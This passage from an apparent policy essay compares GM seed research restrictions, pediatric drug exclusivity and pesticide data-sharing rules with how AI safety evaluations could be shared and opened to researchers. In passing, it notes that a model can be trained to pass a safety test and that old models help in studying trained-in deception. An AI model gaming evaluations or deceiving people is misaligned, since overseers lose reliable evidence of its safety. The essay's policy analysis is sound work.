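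That arrangement would be hard to copy in AI. The free Bell patents had an average of seven and a half years left to run, so a one-time order gave other companies something of lasting value. A frontier model's lead may last only months, while the first Bell suit took seven years. An order limited to existing models would probably open ones that rivals had already matched, and an order that also covered future models would be the standing policy that investors fear. The threat of an order might work faster, as it seems to have done with the transistor.

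However, old models are still useful for some safety research, such as tracing how a particular kind of training produced deception. A rule could give researchers a model's weights and records a fixed time after its release. Developers could plan for this, and rivals would gain little if the researchers worked on the developer's own machines.

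## Genetically modified seeds whose licences restricted independent research

Seed companies restricted not only people who wanted to use an invention to make something else, as Bell and DuPont mostly had, but also scientists who only wanted to know how well a product worked and what harm it did. The seed licences covered genetically modified (GM) crops that farmers were already growing widely. The main dispute was over Bt corn, which carries a gene from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* and makes a protein that kills certain insects. By 2008, it made up more than half of the corn planted in the United States.

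### Why scientists couldn't just buy the seed

US law protects new crop varieties in two main ways. A certificate under the Plant Variety Protection Act of 1970 still lets farmers save seed and scientists do research. An ordinary patent, which a series of court rulings beginning in 1980 made available for plants, gives the owner much more control.

Patent owners generally lose control over how a patented item is used once they sell it. *Seeds for Rent* (Spiegel, Wickham and Zamurs, 2025) explains that seed companies avoid this by licensing the seed for one season. The buyer promises not to save seed from the harvest, and not to use the seed for research or let anyone else do so. These promises bind the buyer even when the law would otherwise allow the research. The tag on the bag often carries the same terms, so a farmer can accept them just by opening the bag.

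Under the licences, a farmer couldn't give a university a few handfuls of seed. Chris DiFonzo, an entomologist at Michigan State University, stayed out of GM fields during her insect surveys because her presence would have put the farmer in breach of contract. *Crop scientists say biotechnology seed companies are thwarting research* (Pollack, 2009) reports that Syngenta's agreement also specifically forbade comparing its crops with a rival's. Scientists had few other suppliers, since four companies now sell about 80 percent of American corn seed.

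### The 2009 statement

In February 2009, 26 corn-insect specialists at public institutions in 16 states complained to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates crops that make their own insecticide. They wrote that the seed licence agreements made it illegal to do truly independent research on "many critical questions", including how well the crops performed, how they affected insects and how to stop pests from becoming resistant. As a result, they said, the agency's scientific advisers saw too little data from public researchers. Another 24 scientists sent a nearly identical statement to a second advisory panel.

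EPA's advisers were about to consider a new product from Pioneer, a seed company owned by DuPont. Farmers who grow Bt corn have to plant some ordinary corn as a refuge, where insects without resistance can survive and mate with any resistant ones. This slows the spread of resistance. The agenda for EPA's *FIFRA Scientific Advisory Panel (SAP) Open Meeting* (2009) indicates that Pioneer wanted approval for a smaller refuge, with the ordinary seed mixed in with the Bt seed. Christian Krupke, who chaired the committee that drafted the scientists' statement, said too few outsiders had been able to look for drawbacks. Pioneer replied that it had worked with universities in the three states most affected by the pest.

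A year later, nine of the scientists published *Conducting public-sector research on commercialized transgenic seed* (Sappington, Ostlie and colleagues, 2010), which lists the kinds of study the restrictions hindered most. Scientists had trouble measuring how much toxin a plant's tissues contain at different ages, checking for effects on streams and harmless insects, and comparing different companies' products. They also needed new permission to follow up a surprising result.

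The 26 scientists withheld their names because nearly all of them needed the companies' cooperation for their work, though several later agreed to be named in the press. Elson Shields of Cornell said that people feared being blacklisted. *Scientific American*'s "Do Seed Companies Control GM Crop Research?" quotes a letter in which he complained that permission could depend on whether a company thought a scientist "friendly" or "hostile". Shields described the group as generally in favour of GM crops, which makes the complaint more credible.

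Getting permission could also keep scientists off the EPA's advisory panels. The agency barred many experienced researchers because their agreements with seed companies looked like ties to industry.

### Studies that companies stopped

*Under wraps* (Waltz, 2009), an investigation for *Nature Biotechnology*, describes several blocked studies. The campaign group GMWatch reprinted the article in full in *New freedom to research GM seeds?* (2010).

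| Study | What happened | Reason or circumstances |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comparison of three companies' insect-resistant corn, Minnesota, 2007 | Syngenta withdrew permission for the second season | New policy against comparisons; Syngenta said its contracts with other companies ruled them out |
| Trials of new GM sugar beets, Minnesota and North Dakota, 2008 | Neither university did any research that season | Monsanto wanted to approve all publications, and cited a lawsuit over the beets |
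| Search for GM genes in maize from Mexican households, 2002 | Three companies declined to supply seed for comparison | One said it had no suitable material; the others suggested alternatives |
| Effects of experimental corn on lady beetles, 2001 | Pioneer forbade publication | The corn was not yet on sale, so the contract allowed this |

The lady beetle case is the most troubling. University laboratories found that nearly all the beetles fed on the corn died after the eighth day of their life cycle. Two years later, Pioneer won approval for corn with the same toxin. In one of the studies Pioneer gave the EPA, it had fed beetles the toxin only through the seventh day. In another, it followed beetles for their whole lives and saw no harm, but it fed them a powder of pollen and prey instead. Pioneer pointed out that the approved corn carried the new genes elsewhere in its genome.

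Much of this account comes from one anonymous researcher, and Pioneer may have been right that its corn was harmless. Repeating the university test with the approved corn was the obvious way to check, but according to the researcher, Pioneer refused permission for that too.

Nobody knows how many studies the companies blocked, and a count of refusals would leave out most of the effect. Shields said that some scientists gave up on the research, some changed their experiments to suit the companies, and others bought seed and broke the agreement. He included a study of monarch butterflies in the last group and called it technically illegal. That laboratory study found that pollen from Bt corn could harm the caterpillars, but later research found no evidence of harm in the field. If scientists had obeyed the contracts, the public might not have learned of either finding.

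### The companies' reasons

Companies said they needed to protect their technology, which the industry estimated could cost $100 million per crop to develop. The National Academies' *Social and Economic Effects of Genetically Engineered Crops* finds robust evidence that intellectual property protection increases private investment in seeds. But most of a company's potential losses come from copying. The same publication cites an estimate that farmers who save seed cost the industry nearly $7 billion a year across 18 countries. A company loses almost nothing when a university grows a few test rows and then destroys them, unless the results are bad. The research ban therefore probably added little to the incentive to develop new crops, most of which was already protected by the ban on saving seed.

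Companies also cited their legal duties. A Pioneer executive said that government regulation of GM crops required "very strict control measures". An EPA spokesman replied that the government required companies only to manage insect resistance and that they had added the other restrictions themselves. The legal argument is stronger for seeds that regulators haven't approved, because an accident in a university's field could leave the company liable. The maker of StarLink, a GM corn approved only as animal feed, paid over $120 million to settle lawsuits after the corn was found in human food.

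Companies also worried about poorly run trials, because campaigners were quick to publicise any bad result. Sappington and colleagues accept that this gave companies a strong motive to keep out unqualified researchers. That motive doesn't explain the Minnesota case, though. Syngenta had already allowed the scientist to run the same comparison for a season, and stopped him because of a new policy on comparisons, not a flaw in his methods.

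### The research principles

In June 2009 the American Seed Trade Association brought company representatives and scientists together in Ames, Iowa, and drafted research principles, which it approved that September. Antitrust law prevented it from making its members adopt them uniformly, so each company decided for itself.

The scientists wanted the research ban removed from the seed bags, but the companies refused, citing competition. They instead offered universities blanket agreements that let university scientists do most kinds of research for several years without asking about each project. Monsanto said these scientists would be free to publish if they gave the company reasonable notice, according to Resilience's *Companies put restrictions on research into GM crops* (2010). Monsanto also signed a similar licence with scientists at the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) in August 2010.

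| Research the principles covered | Research they left out |
| --- | --- |
| Yields and growing methods | Breeding new plants from the seed |
| Comparisons of how well products work | Reverse engineering of patented traits |
| Composition and use as animal feed | Methods for detecting patented traits |
| Pests, including resistance | Changes or improvements to patented traits |
| Effects on the environment | |

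The principles apply only to seeds already on sale. They would have covered the Minnesota comparison and the sugar beet trials. They would not have stopped Pioneer from suppressing the first lady beetle study, but they should have allowed researchers to repeat it with the approved corn. The search for GM genes in Mexican maize would probably still have needed special permission, because it depended on detecting patented traits.

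The principles were also worded broadly enough that companies disagreed about what they allowed. Two large companies told scientists informally that the principles let them breed colonies of resistant insects, which are useful for studying how resistance develops, but two others thought the principles excluded this. A single company that did not adopt the principles could still prevent a comparison of all the products on the market.

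### Access after the agreements

Four years after the statement, Shields said in Grist's *Genetically modified seed research* that the system was working fine for scientists at major agricultural universities that had agreements. Monsanto's agreements covered every university in the country, while other companies chose which ones to sign with. The trade association's president said some smaller companies didn't have enough lawyers to contact every university. Shields suspected that a company might also leave out a university because it disliked a particular scientist's work. That would be hard to prove, because the company would never have to reject a study.

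Shields also conceded that he could have studied Monsanto's seed before 2009, because the company already had agreements with universities. "We just didn't know it," he said. Some of the research was therefore lost because nobody had told the scientists they had permission, much as academics had been unsure what Celera allowed.

The philosopher Justin Biddle was more critical of the arrangement. Hicks and Millstein's *Genetically Modified Organisms* reports his objections that it covered only about 100 American universities and nobody abroad, that it was unclear whether it covered research on health effects, and that a company could abandon it at any time.

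Glenna, Tooker and colleagues (2015) surveyed entomologists in two regional research groups for *Intellectual Property, Scientific Independence, and the Efficacy and Environmental Impacts*. About 24 of the 38 who answered were satisfied with the agreement. Of the 29 who worked in the public sector, 9 said an industry partner had hindered their research on how well a GM crop worked or how it affected the environment, and 17 said they would do such research if the seed bag didn't prohibit it. The last figure is hard to interpret because people already doing the research under a blanket agreement could also say yes. The sample is very small, but 9 out of 29 is still a lot for a problem that the agreement was supposed to solve, though some of those incidents may have happened before it.

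By 2014 researchers had documented corn rootworms resistant to Bt corn in farmers' fields. Many of the 26 scientists studied this pest, and resistance was one of the risks that the group had said it couldn't study independently. Freer research might not have prevented the resistance, since many farmers also neglected to plant refuges.

The standard contracts have changed little. Spiegel and colleagues found in 2025 that Bayer (which bought Monsanto), Corteva (which now owns Pioneer) and Syngenta all still barred growers from using seed for research. USDA (2024) reported that plant breeders sometimes dropped a line of research because they couldn't tell what a patent covered. It advised its own researchers to talk to a lawyer before abandoning a project.

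### Seed contracts and AI terms of service

AI companies' terms restrict ordinary testers less than the seed contracts did. The table compares the seed contracts with the standard terms of OpenAI and Anthropic as of 2025.

| Subject | Seed contracts | AI terms of service |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing | Forbidden without the company's permission | Mostly allowed, but users may not bypass safeguards without permission |
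| Comparison with rivals | Syngenta banned it | No general ban |
| Reverse engineering | Forbidden, and left out of the 2009 principles | Forbidden |
| Building on the product | No breeding | No competing models |
| Publication | Negotiated with the company, sometimes with a right of approval | No approval needed for ordinary users |
| Changes to the terms | The company can make them alone | The company can make them alone |

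Anyone with an account can compare Claude with GPT and publish the results, but in 2008 an entomologist couldn't legally do the same with two brands of genetically modified corn. Safety researchers have more trouble because their work often requires things that are still forbidden. For example, testing a safeguard means trying to get past it, which is why some researchers want a legal safe harbour. The ban on reverse engineering also matters more in AI, because interpretability researchers have to study a model's internal workings, while an ecologist can measure how corn affects beetles without analysing its genes.

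AI companies still negotiate deeper access with one organisation at a time, as seed companies did before 2009. If they switch to blanket agreements, they should state whether doubtful cases are covered, which the seed companies failed to do for research on resistant insects. They should also accept any institution that meets the conditions, because otherwise a company can avoid its critics by never offering them an agreement.

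AI companies can also enforce their terms more easily than seed companies can. A seed company can't alter seed that a scientist has already bought, and it may never find out about an unauthorised experiment. The developer of a closed model can see each test, suspend the account halfway through, or change or retire the model before anyone can repeat the work. An agreement for AI research would therefore need a promise, which seed scientists didn't need, to keep a fixed version of the model available until the study and any attempt to replicate it are finished.

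Testing AI, like growing GM plants, can produce something dangerous. GM plants can spread pollen or get into the food supply, so the seed agreements forbid scientists to release them after an experiment. That rule suits nearly every field trial, but the danger of testing a model depends on what is being tested. A test of whether it flatters users is harmless, while a successful test of its hacking ability may produce a working attack, which publishing the full transcript would give to everyone. Reasonable notice, as Monsanto asked for, would be enough for most findings about AI. For a working attack, the researcher could publish the result at once and withhold the method until the developer has had a set period to fix the problem.

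## Paying for safety tests: medicines for children and pesticides

Seed companies could stop university scientists from studying their corn, but they still had to produce their own safety studies, because the EPA wouldn't approve insect-killing crops without them. Such studies are expensive, and a rival that sells the same product would like to rely on them for free. American law makes safety studies worth paying for in two ways. A drug company that tests a medicine in children gets six more months without competition, and a pesticide company can charge rivals that rely on its data.

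### Six more months without generics

Doctors often give children medicines that companies have tested only in adults, and have to guess the dose. Historically, only a quarter of drugs on the US market had enough data to support instructions for treating children, according to *Economic Return of Clinical Trials Performed Under the Pediatric Exclusivity Program* (Li, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2007). In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) encouraged companies to collect more data, but few did. Congress added a reward in 1997.

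The FDA sends the company a written request that specifies the condition to study, the number and design of the trials, and how many children to enrol. If the company does the work, the FDA keeps generic copies of the drug off the market for an extra six months. The company gets the six months whatever the trials find, according to the 2024 study *Pediatric Exclusivity Revenues for Cancer Drugs*. This is sensible, because a company rewarded only for favourable results would avoid testing the drugs most likely to harm children. If the company declines the request, the FDA can ask a foundation linked to the National Institutes of Health to fund the research, with no reward for the company, according to Pharmaceutical Executive's *Kid Tested, Government Approved*.

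Six months of exclusivity are worth more for a drug that sells more. Li and colleagues assumed that a company gives a 10 percent discount on its listed sales, spends half of what remains on making and selling the drug, and pays 30 percent tax on the rest. The company keeps 31.5 cents of each dollar of listed sales, so six months are worth about 16 cents for every dollar of annual sales. That comes to $158 million for a drug with annual sales of $1 billion, and $8 million for one with $50 million. The study's value to children depends on other things, such as how many of them take the drug and how wrong their doctors' guesses have been. These affect the reward only insofar as children's prescriptions add to sales.

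Li and colleagues estimated costs and returns for nine drugs whose makers submitted studies between 2002 and 2004. The table shows five of them.

| Condition | Annual sales | Cost of studies after tax | Net gain | Result for children |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acid reflux | $4.0 billion | $7 million | $508 million | Approved from age 1 |
| Depression and anxiety | $2.7 billion | $35 million | $242 million | No proven benefit; warning about suicidal behaviour |
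| Tumours | $775 million | $4 million | $119 million | Safety and effectiveness still not established |
| High blood pressure | $292 million | $10 million | $41 million | New dosing information |
| Bacterial infection | $45 million | $13 million | −$9 million | Approved from about three months of age |

The maker of the antibiotic lost money on studies that gave doctors an approved treatment for babies, while the maker of the tumour drug gained $119 million from a single trial that did not reduce the uncertainty in its label.

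Across all nine drugs, the median set of studies cost $12.3 million before tax, and the median net gain was $134 million. Those returns are higher than usual because five of the nine drugs had sales of more than $1 billion, compared with 22 percent of the 59 drugs that companies submitted in those years. Li and colleagues give the median sales of the 59 as $181 million, though one of their tables implies a higher figure. For a drug with sales of $181 million, the six months would bring in about $29 million, nearly three times the median cost of the studies after tax. That return is good but not outrageous, and the estimate leaves out the cost of animal tests and of making liquid versions for small children.

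Critics called the programme a windfall, and Congress considered cutting the reward to three months. That would have halved the income from the reward for every drug, including those that barely broke even, while the best-selling drugs would still have made a large profit. A payment tied to the cost of the study would work better, although companies would then have less reason to keep costs down.

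The returns stayed high for drugs that earned the extension between 2007 and 2012. A 2018 study by Michael Sinha and colleagues covered 54 of these drugs and found a median cost of $36.4 million and a median net return of $176 million, according to *The Use of Off-Label Medications in Newborn Infants Despite an Approved Alternative*. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, describes the $36.4 million as the cost per trial, but the total of $4.9 billion fits a cost per drug much better. Patients and insurers pay for the reward because they wait six months longer for cheaper generics. Sinha and colleagues suggested that the government consider funding the studies directly.

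### What doctors learned, and when

The reward led companies to complete more than 300 studies by May 2008, which resulted in 148 changes to drug labels, according to *Recent developments and strategies in pediatric pharmacology research in the USA*. Li and colleagues report that about a third of the earlier label changes reflected an important difference between children and adults in dose, safety or effectiveness. Of the 59 drugs from 2002 to 2004, 12 did not work in children for the condition studied. Later results were similarly mixed, with 31 of Sinha's 54 drugs proving safe and effective in children in at least one trial.

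In 2006 Daniel Benjamin and colleagues reported that medical journals had published 113 of the 253 studies that companies submitted to the FDA from 1998 to 2004, or 45 percent. Studies with a favourable effect on the label were more likely to be published. The FDA posts summaries of its own reviews, so doctors could learn the main result of an unpublished trial, but they had less information for checking it.

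Companies studied drugs with modest sales as well as their best sellers. At least 18 of the 59 drugs had sales below $200 million, and the 59 treated a wide range of conditions, most commonly infections, cancer and heart disease. But the reward gives companies no reason to study drugs that already have generic competitors, including many that children take, because those drugs have no exclusivity left to extend. The reward is also too small for drugs with very low sales. Under Li's assumptions, a drug needs sales of about $66 million a year for the reward to repay the median cost of the studies.

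The programme also gives companies little reason to hurry. The extra six months come at the end of a drug's exclusivity, so a company can finish the trials years after adults start using the drug and still collect the full reward. The 2024 study of cancer drugs found revenue data for four that had earned the extension, which the FDA granted 11 to 13 years after first approving each drug. The extensions were worth between $42 million and $741 million, and only one of the four drugs gained an approved use in children. A research network, the Children's Oncology Group, ran nine of the 12 trials, so the companies were rewarded for work that others had largely done, though they bore $156 million in costs.

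### A requirement without a reward

Since 2003 the FDA has also been able to require studies in children without giving anything in return. *How young children reliably and validly self-report* explains that it can do so when many children are likely to use a drug, or when the drug would be an important improvement on existing treatments. These conditions reflect the value of a study much better than a drug's sales do. The rule also costs patients less, because it doesn't delay generics.

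But the requirement generally covers only the condition for which the company wants to sell the drug to adults. For example, a company with a new drug for lung cancer, which children almost never get, did not have to test it on a childhood tumour that it might also treat. Congress partly closed this gap for cancer drugs in 2017. The voluntary reward complements the requirement because the FDA can use it to request studies of other conditions. A requirement seems better when the regulator knows which test it wants and the test is a small part of the cost of a profitable product. A reward makes more sense when the test goes beyond the product's intended use or the extra cost might lead the company to drop the product.

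### Do companies avoid long trials?

Rewarding companies with exclusivity works only if they respond to it. In *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, Budish, Roin and Williams (2015) looked for this response in cancer research. Drug companies usually apply for their 20-year patents before they begin clinical trials, so each year of trials takes a year from protected sales. One trial of a drug for advanced prostate cancer took three years, because patients died soon enough for researchers to see whether the drug prolonged their lives. A trial for early prostate cancer took 18 years. A company paid for the three-year trial, and the US National Cancer Institute paid for the 18-year one.

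The economists' model compares the company's reward with the benefit to society. If trials take *T* years and succeed with probability *p*, the company can expect

*p*(*d*^*T* − *d*^20)/(1 − *d*)

years of monopoly, where *d* is the weight given to each year relative to the year before. It reflects both impatience and the chance that a better drug comes along. Society can use the drug after the patent expires, so its expected years of use are *pd*^*T*/(1 − *d*). The table takes *d* as 0.95 and assumes that the trial succeeds.

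| Length of trial | Company's years of monopoly | Society's years of use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 years | 10.0 | 17.1 |
| 18 years | 0.8 | 7.9 |

In the model, the longer trial cuts society's benefit from the drug by about half and the company's reward by 92 percent. Companies more impatient than society would avoid the longer trial even more strongly. The model leaves out the patent extensions that some drugs receive, which would weaken the effect.

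Budish and colleagues matched records of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with data on patients' survival. They found nearly 12,000 trials for cancers that had spread to distant parts of the body, where about 10 percent of patients survived five years, but just over 6,000 for cancers that had not spread, where about 70 percent did. The difference could mean that scientists had more good ideas for treating advanced cancer, so the economists made two further comparisons.

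For some cancers, mainly of the blood, the FDA accepts a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that stands in for survival, such as a change in blood counts. Trials can then be short even if patients live for many years. Among these cancers, longer survival was not associated with less research. IFP, a think tank, reports that the FDA relied on surrogates in 92 percent of approvals for blood cancers and 53 percent for solid tumours, and that blood cancers attracted 112 percent more private investment. In the other comparison, between company-funded and publicly funded trials, both kinds were rarer where survival was long. The drop was significantly larger for company-funded trials, although a lack of scientific ideas should have affected both kinds.

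The economists estimate that American patients diagnosed in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of long trials, worth $89 billion at $100,000 a year. This estimate assumes that blood cancers are a fair guide to what would happen to solid tumours if trials were shorter, and that more trials would bring similar gains in survival. But the two kinds of cancer may differ in other ways.

The study is good evidence that companies neglect research that takes a long time to pay off. It is weaker evidence about exclusivity, because it doesn't show whether short patents or impatient managers are responsible. Heidi Williams, who also wrote the study of Celera's genes, told an audience that the estimates "cannot speak directly to patents" (Williams (2019), in *What inventions are we missing?*). If managers are the problem, extra months at the end of a patent would do little, while surrogate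 endpoints or public money would help in either case. But a surrogate that doesn't predict survival would be worse than a slow trial, because regulators would approve useless drugs on the strength of it.

### How pesticide companies share data

Pesticide law requires safety studies and sets rules for who may rely on them, rather than rewarding a company for each study. To sell a pesticide in the United States, a company must show the EPA that the product won't cause unreasonable harm to people or the environment. A second company that wants to sell the same chemical could repeat the tests, but that would waste money and animals and produce no new information.

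Congress tried to deal with this in 1972 by letting the second company use the first one's data for a reasonable fee. But the law exempted trade secrets, and manufacturers argued that nearly all their safety data were trade secrets. New registrations "ground to a virtual halt", according to a Senate report quoted in the Supreme Court's *Thomas v. Union Carbide Agricultural Products Co* (1985). Large manufacturers and their smaller competitors then worked out a compromise, which Congress adopted in 1978.

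Under the current law, the U.S. Code's *Registration of pesticides*, a company that registers a new active ingredient has exclusive use of its data for ten years. It can gain up to three more years by testing the product for minor uses, such as on crops that few farmers grow. After the exclusive period, rivals can rely on any study less than 15 years old if they offer to pay for it, and can use older studies for free.

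According to the EPA's *Pesticide Registration Manual*, the second company lists the studies it wants to rely on or cites everything relevant in the agency's files. It sends the studies' owner an offer to pay and certifies to the EPA that it has done so. The offer needn't name a price, and the EPA doesn't wait for the companies to agree on one before it registers the product. If they haven't agreed after 90 days, either can demand arbitration. The arbitrators' decision is final unless someone committed fraud or similar misconduct. An owner that refuses to take part loses its right to payment. The second company loses its registration if it refuses to take part or to pay.

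This order of events prevents the owner from using an argument about price to keep a rival out. In the malathion dispute described below, the second company had been selling the pesticide for about three years before the arbitrators decided what it owed.

The law also covers tests not yet done. If the EPA decides it needs more data about a pesticide already on sale, it notifies every company that sells the pesticide. The companies have 90 days to show that they are getting the data, and can agree to run the tests jointly and split the cost. The EPA can suspend the registration of a company that does nothing. A company therefore can't save money by waiting for its rivals to pay, the behavior that made the $12 million safety method in the earlier example fail.

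The 1978 law also usefully lets the EPA release health, safety and environmental studies to the public, though not to representatives of foreign and multinational pesticide companies. Publication doesn't destroy the owner's reward, because a rival that has read a study must still pay before using it to get a product approved. Drug companies had no such reassurance about publishing their trials in children, although they had already received their reward.

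### Monsanto's lawsuit

Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on the safety data it gave the EPA. It sued, arguing that the government was taking its property by letting competitors use the data and the public read them. The US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property without fair compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court agreed that trade secrets can be property but said the outcome depended on what the government had promised when Monsanto handed over the data.

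Before October 1972, the law did not promise secrecy, so Monsanto had no claim. From then until the end of September 1978, the law guaranteed the confidentiality of data that companies marked as trade secrets. Using or disclosing those data could be a taking, but Monsanto would have to seek payment from its rivals through arbitration before seeking it from the government. From October 1978, Monsanto knew the new terms and could choose whether to register its products under them. The year after its Monsanto ruling, the court also upheld the use of arbitrators in place of judges in the *Union Carbide* case.

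A government that wants AI companies to share safety data should therefore announce the terms before it collects any. If it promised to keep the results confidential and later gave them to competitors, it might have to pay for them.

### What is a study worth?

Congress never told the arbitrators how to set the price. The EPA had tried to find a formula in the 1970s, hired a consultant who advised against having one, and withdrew its proposal after many complaints. One of its officials told Congress, "We frankly don't know how to do it." Large manufacturers wanted payment for what the data were worth to the rival, including the profit from reaching the market years earlier. Smaller companies wanted to pay only a share of the testing costs.

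Test data can be worth far more to a competitor than a share of what it cost to produce. In 1983 arbitrators decided what PPG owed Stauffer for data on butylate, a weedkiller. PPG's equal share of the cost was about $1.5 million, but the data let it start selling five years earlier, which the arbitrators valued at about $14 million, according to *Determining Compensation for Subsequent Use of Test Data Under FIFRA* (1986). They ordered PPG to pay half the cost and a royalty on each pound it sold. PPG asked the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia to overturn the award, but in *PPG Industries, Inc. v. Stauffer Chemical Co* (1986) the judge found that the law set no standard the arbitrators could have broken.

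Later disputes ended differently. Griffin relied on 118 of Cheminova's studies of malathion, an insecticide, and argued that it should pay less because it had a smaller share of the market. The arbitrators disagreed because both companies had the same opportunity to compete (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Cheminova A/S v. Griffin L.L.C*, 2002). Drexel and Syngenta, which sold the weedkiller atrazine, divided their costs by market share after arbitration (Taft, *Sixth Circuit Limits Contractual Recovery of FIFRA "Data Compensation" Costs*).

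| Pesticide | Payment |
| --- | --- |
| Butylate | Half the cost of the tests ($1.465 million), plus 15 cents a pound from 1983 to 1992 |
| Malathion | $13.26 million, close to half the cost |
| Atrazine | Shares of the cost in proportion to market share |

The 1986 article argues for sharing costs, because Congress wanted more competition and companies would be less likely to compete if the price took away the benefit of entering the market early. That seems right for data the law requires anyway. The original company had years of exclusive sales to earn a profit, and cost is much easier to prove than the profit a rival might have lost. But even cost-based disputes are expensive. The malathion arbitration took about 18 months, with 11 days of hearings and 16 witnesses. Some companies still don't pay, and JD Supra's *U.S. District Court Affirms FIFRA Arbitration Award* reports that data owners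 increasingly ask courts to enforce their awards.

### The European rule for chemicals

The European Union sets more of the cost-sharing rules in advance. Companies that make or import the same chemical must generally join one registration and share the data for it, including any tests on vertebrate animals. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/9* (2016) sets out how they should divide the cost. They must list the cost of each study, and no company has to pay for data that its own registration doesn't require. This protects small companies, since the EU requires less data from those that sell small amounts. If the companies can't agree on a formula, each pays an equal share. When another company joins later, it pays its share and the earlier ones get refunds.

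The Commission wrote these rules because the original ones had worked badly, especially for small companies. The default of equal shares gives everyone a rough idea of what will happen if talks fail, which American pesticide companies don't have. An equal share can still be a heavy burden for a small company that needs all the same data as a large one.

### Sharing a $12 million AI evaluation

Congress couldn't easily offer AI developers the reward that drug companies get for testing medicines in children. The FDA can reward those companies by keeping generic versions off the market for another six months, but no agency keeps rival AI models off the market, so an AI developer has no official period of exclusivity to extend. The rules for pesticides and chemicals are easier to adapt for AI.

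Suppose a regulator requires three AI companies to find out whether their models could help an amateur make a biological weapon. An evaluation costs $12 million, so the companies would spend $36 million in total if each paid for its own. The table shows what they would pay for a shared evaluation.

| | Large company | Medium company | Small company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Annual revenue | $900 million | $280 million | $20 million |
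| Equal payment | $4 million | $4 million | $4 million |
| As a share of revenue | 0.4% | 1.4% | 20% |
| Revenue-based payment | $9 million | $2.8 million | $0.2 million |
| As a share of revenue | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Equal payment could drive the small company out of business. Revenue-based payment avoids this, and even the large company pays $3 million less than it would for its own evaluation. But the large company agrees to pay only because the law requires the evaluation. If the evaluation were voluntary and worth $5 million to each company, as in the earlier example, the large company would refuse to pay $9 million.

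It could also object, as Cheminova did, that a small company may soon grow large. The companies could address this by basing payments on revenue over the next few years, much as PPG paid a royalty on later sales. If a fourth company with revenue of $300 million joined, it would pay $2.4 million under the revenue-based rule, and the other three would share that sum as a refund. Under equal payment, it would pay $3 million, and each of the others would get $1 million back.

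All this depends on a regulator requiring the evaluation. Pesticide companies pay for each other's data because they can't sell their products without it. In the United States, vetting of AI models is still voluntary, so a company that didn't want to pay its share could skip the evaluation. The EU requires evaluations of the most capable models, but its code of practice makes an exception for models about as safe as ones already assessed. This resembles relying on another company's pesticide data, except that nobody has to pay.

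The products also have to be comparable. PPG's butylate was the same chemical as Stauffer's, so a study of one applied to the other. Claude and GPT have different training and safeguards, so showing that one can't help an amateur make a weapon is little evidence that the other can't. The pesticide rule would work best for companies that offer the same open-weight model. If five of them sell access to Kimi K3.1 Pro, they could share one evaluation of its dangerous abilities, although each would still need to test its own filters. Companies that fine-tune the model could share part of the evaluation and repeat the rest, because further training can remove safeguards or add abilities.

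Developers of different models can share the tests but not the results. Suppose $9 million of the $12 million goes on designing the evaluation, recruiting biologists and checking that the questions measure real danger, and $3 million on running it on one model. Three companies would then spend $18 million in total, or $6 million each if they split it equally. They would save half the cost of separate evaluations, instead of the two thirds they would save if they could share results. Each company would have to pay the $3 million again for each new model, so a regulator should also decide which updates are large enough to need a new test.

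A shared AI safety test needs more protection than shared pesticide data, because a model can be trained to pass a test and a chemical can't. An independent organisation should keep the questions and run the test, while the companies pay for it and see only enough of the results to fix the problems it finds. The regulator could publish the overall findings without letting rivals avoid their share of the cost, since each company would still need its own model tested.
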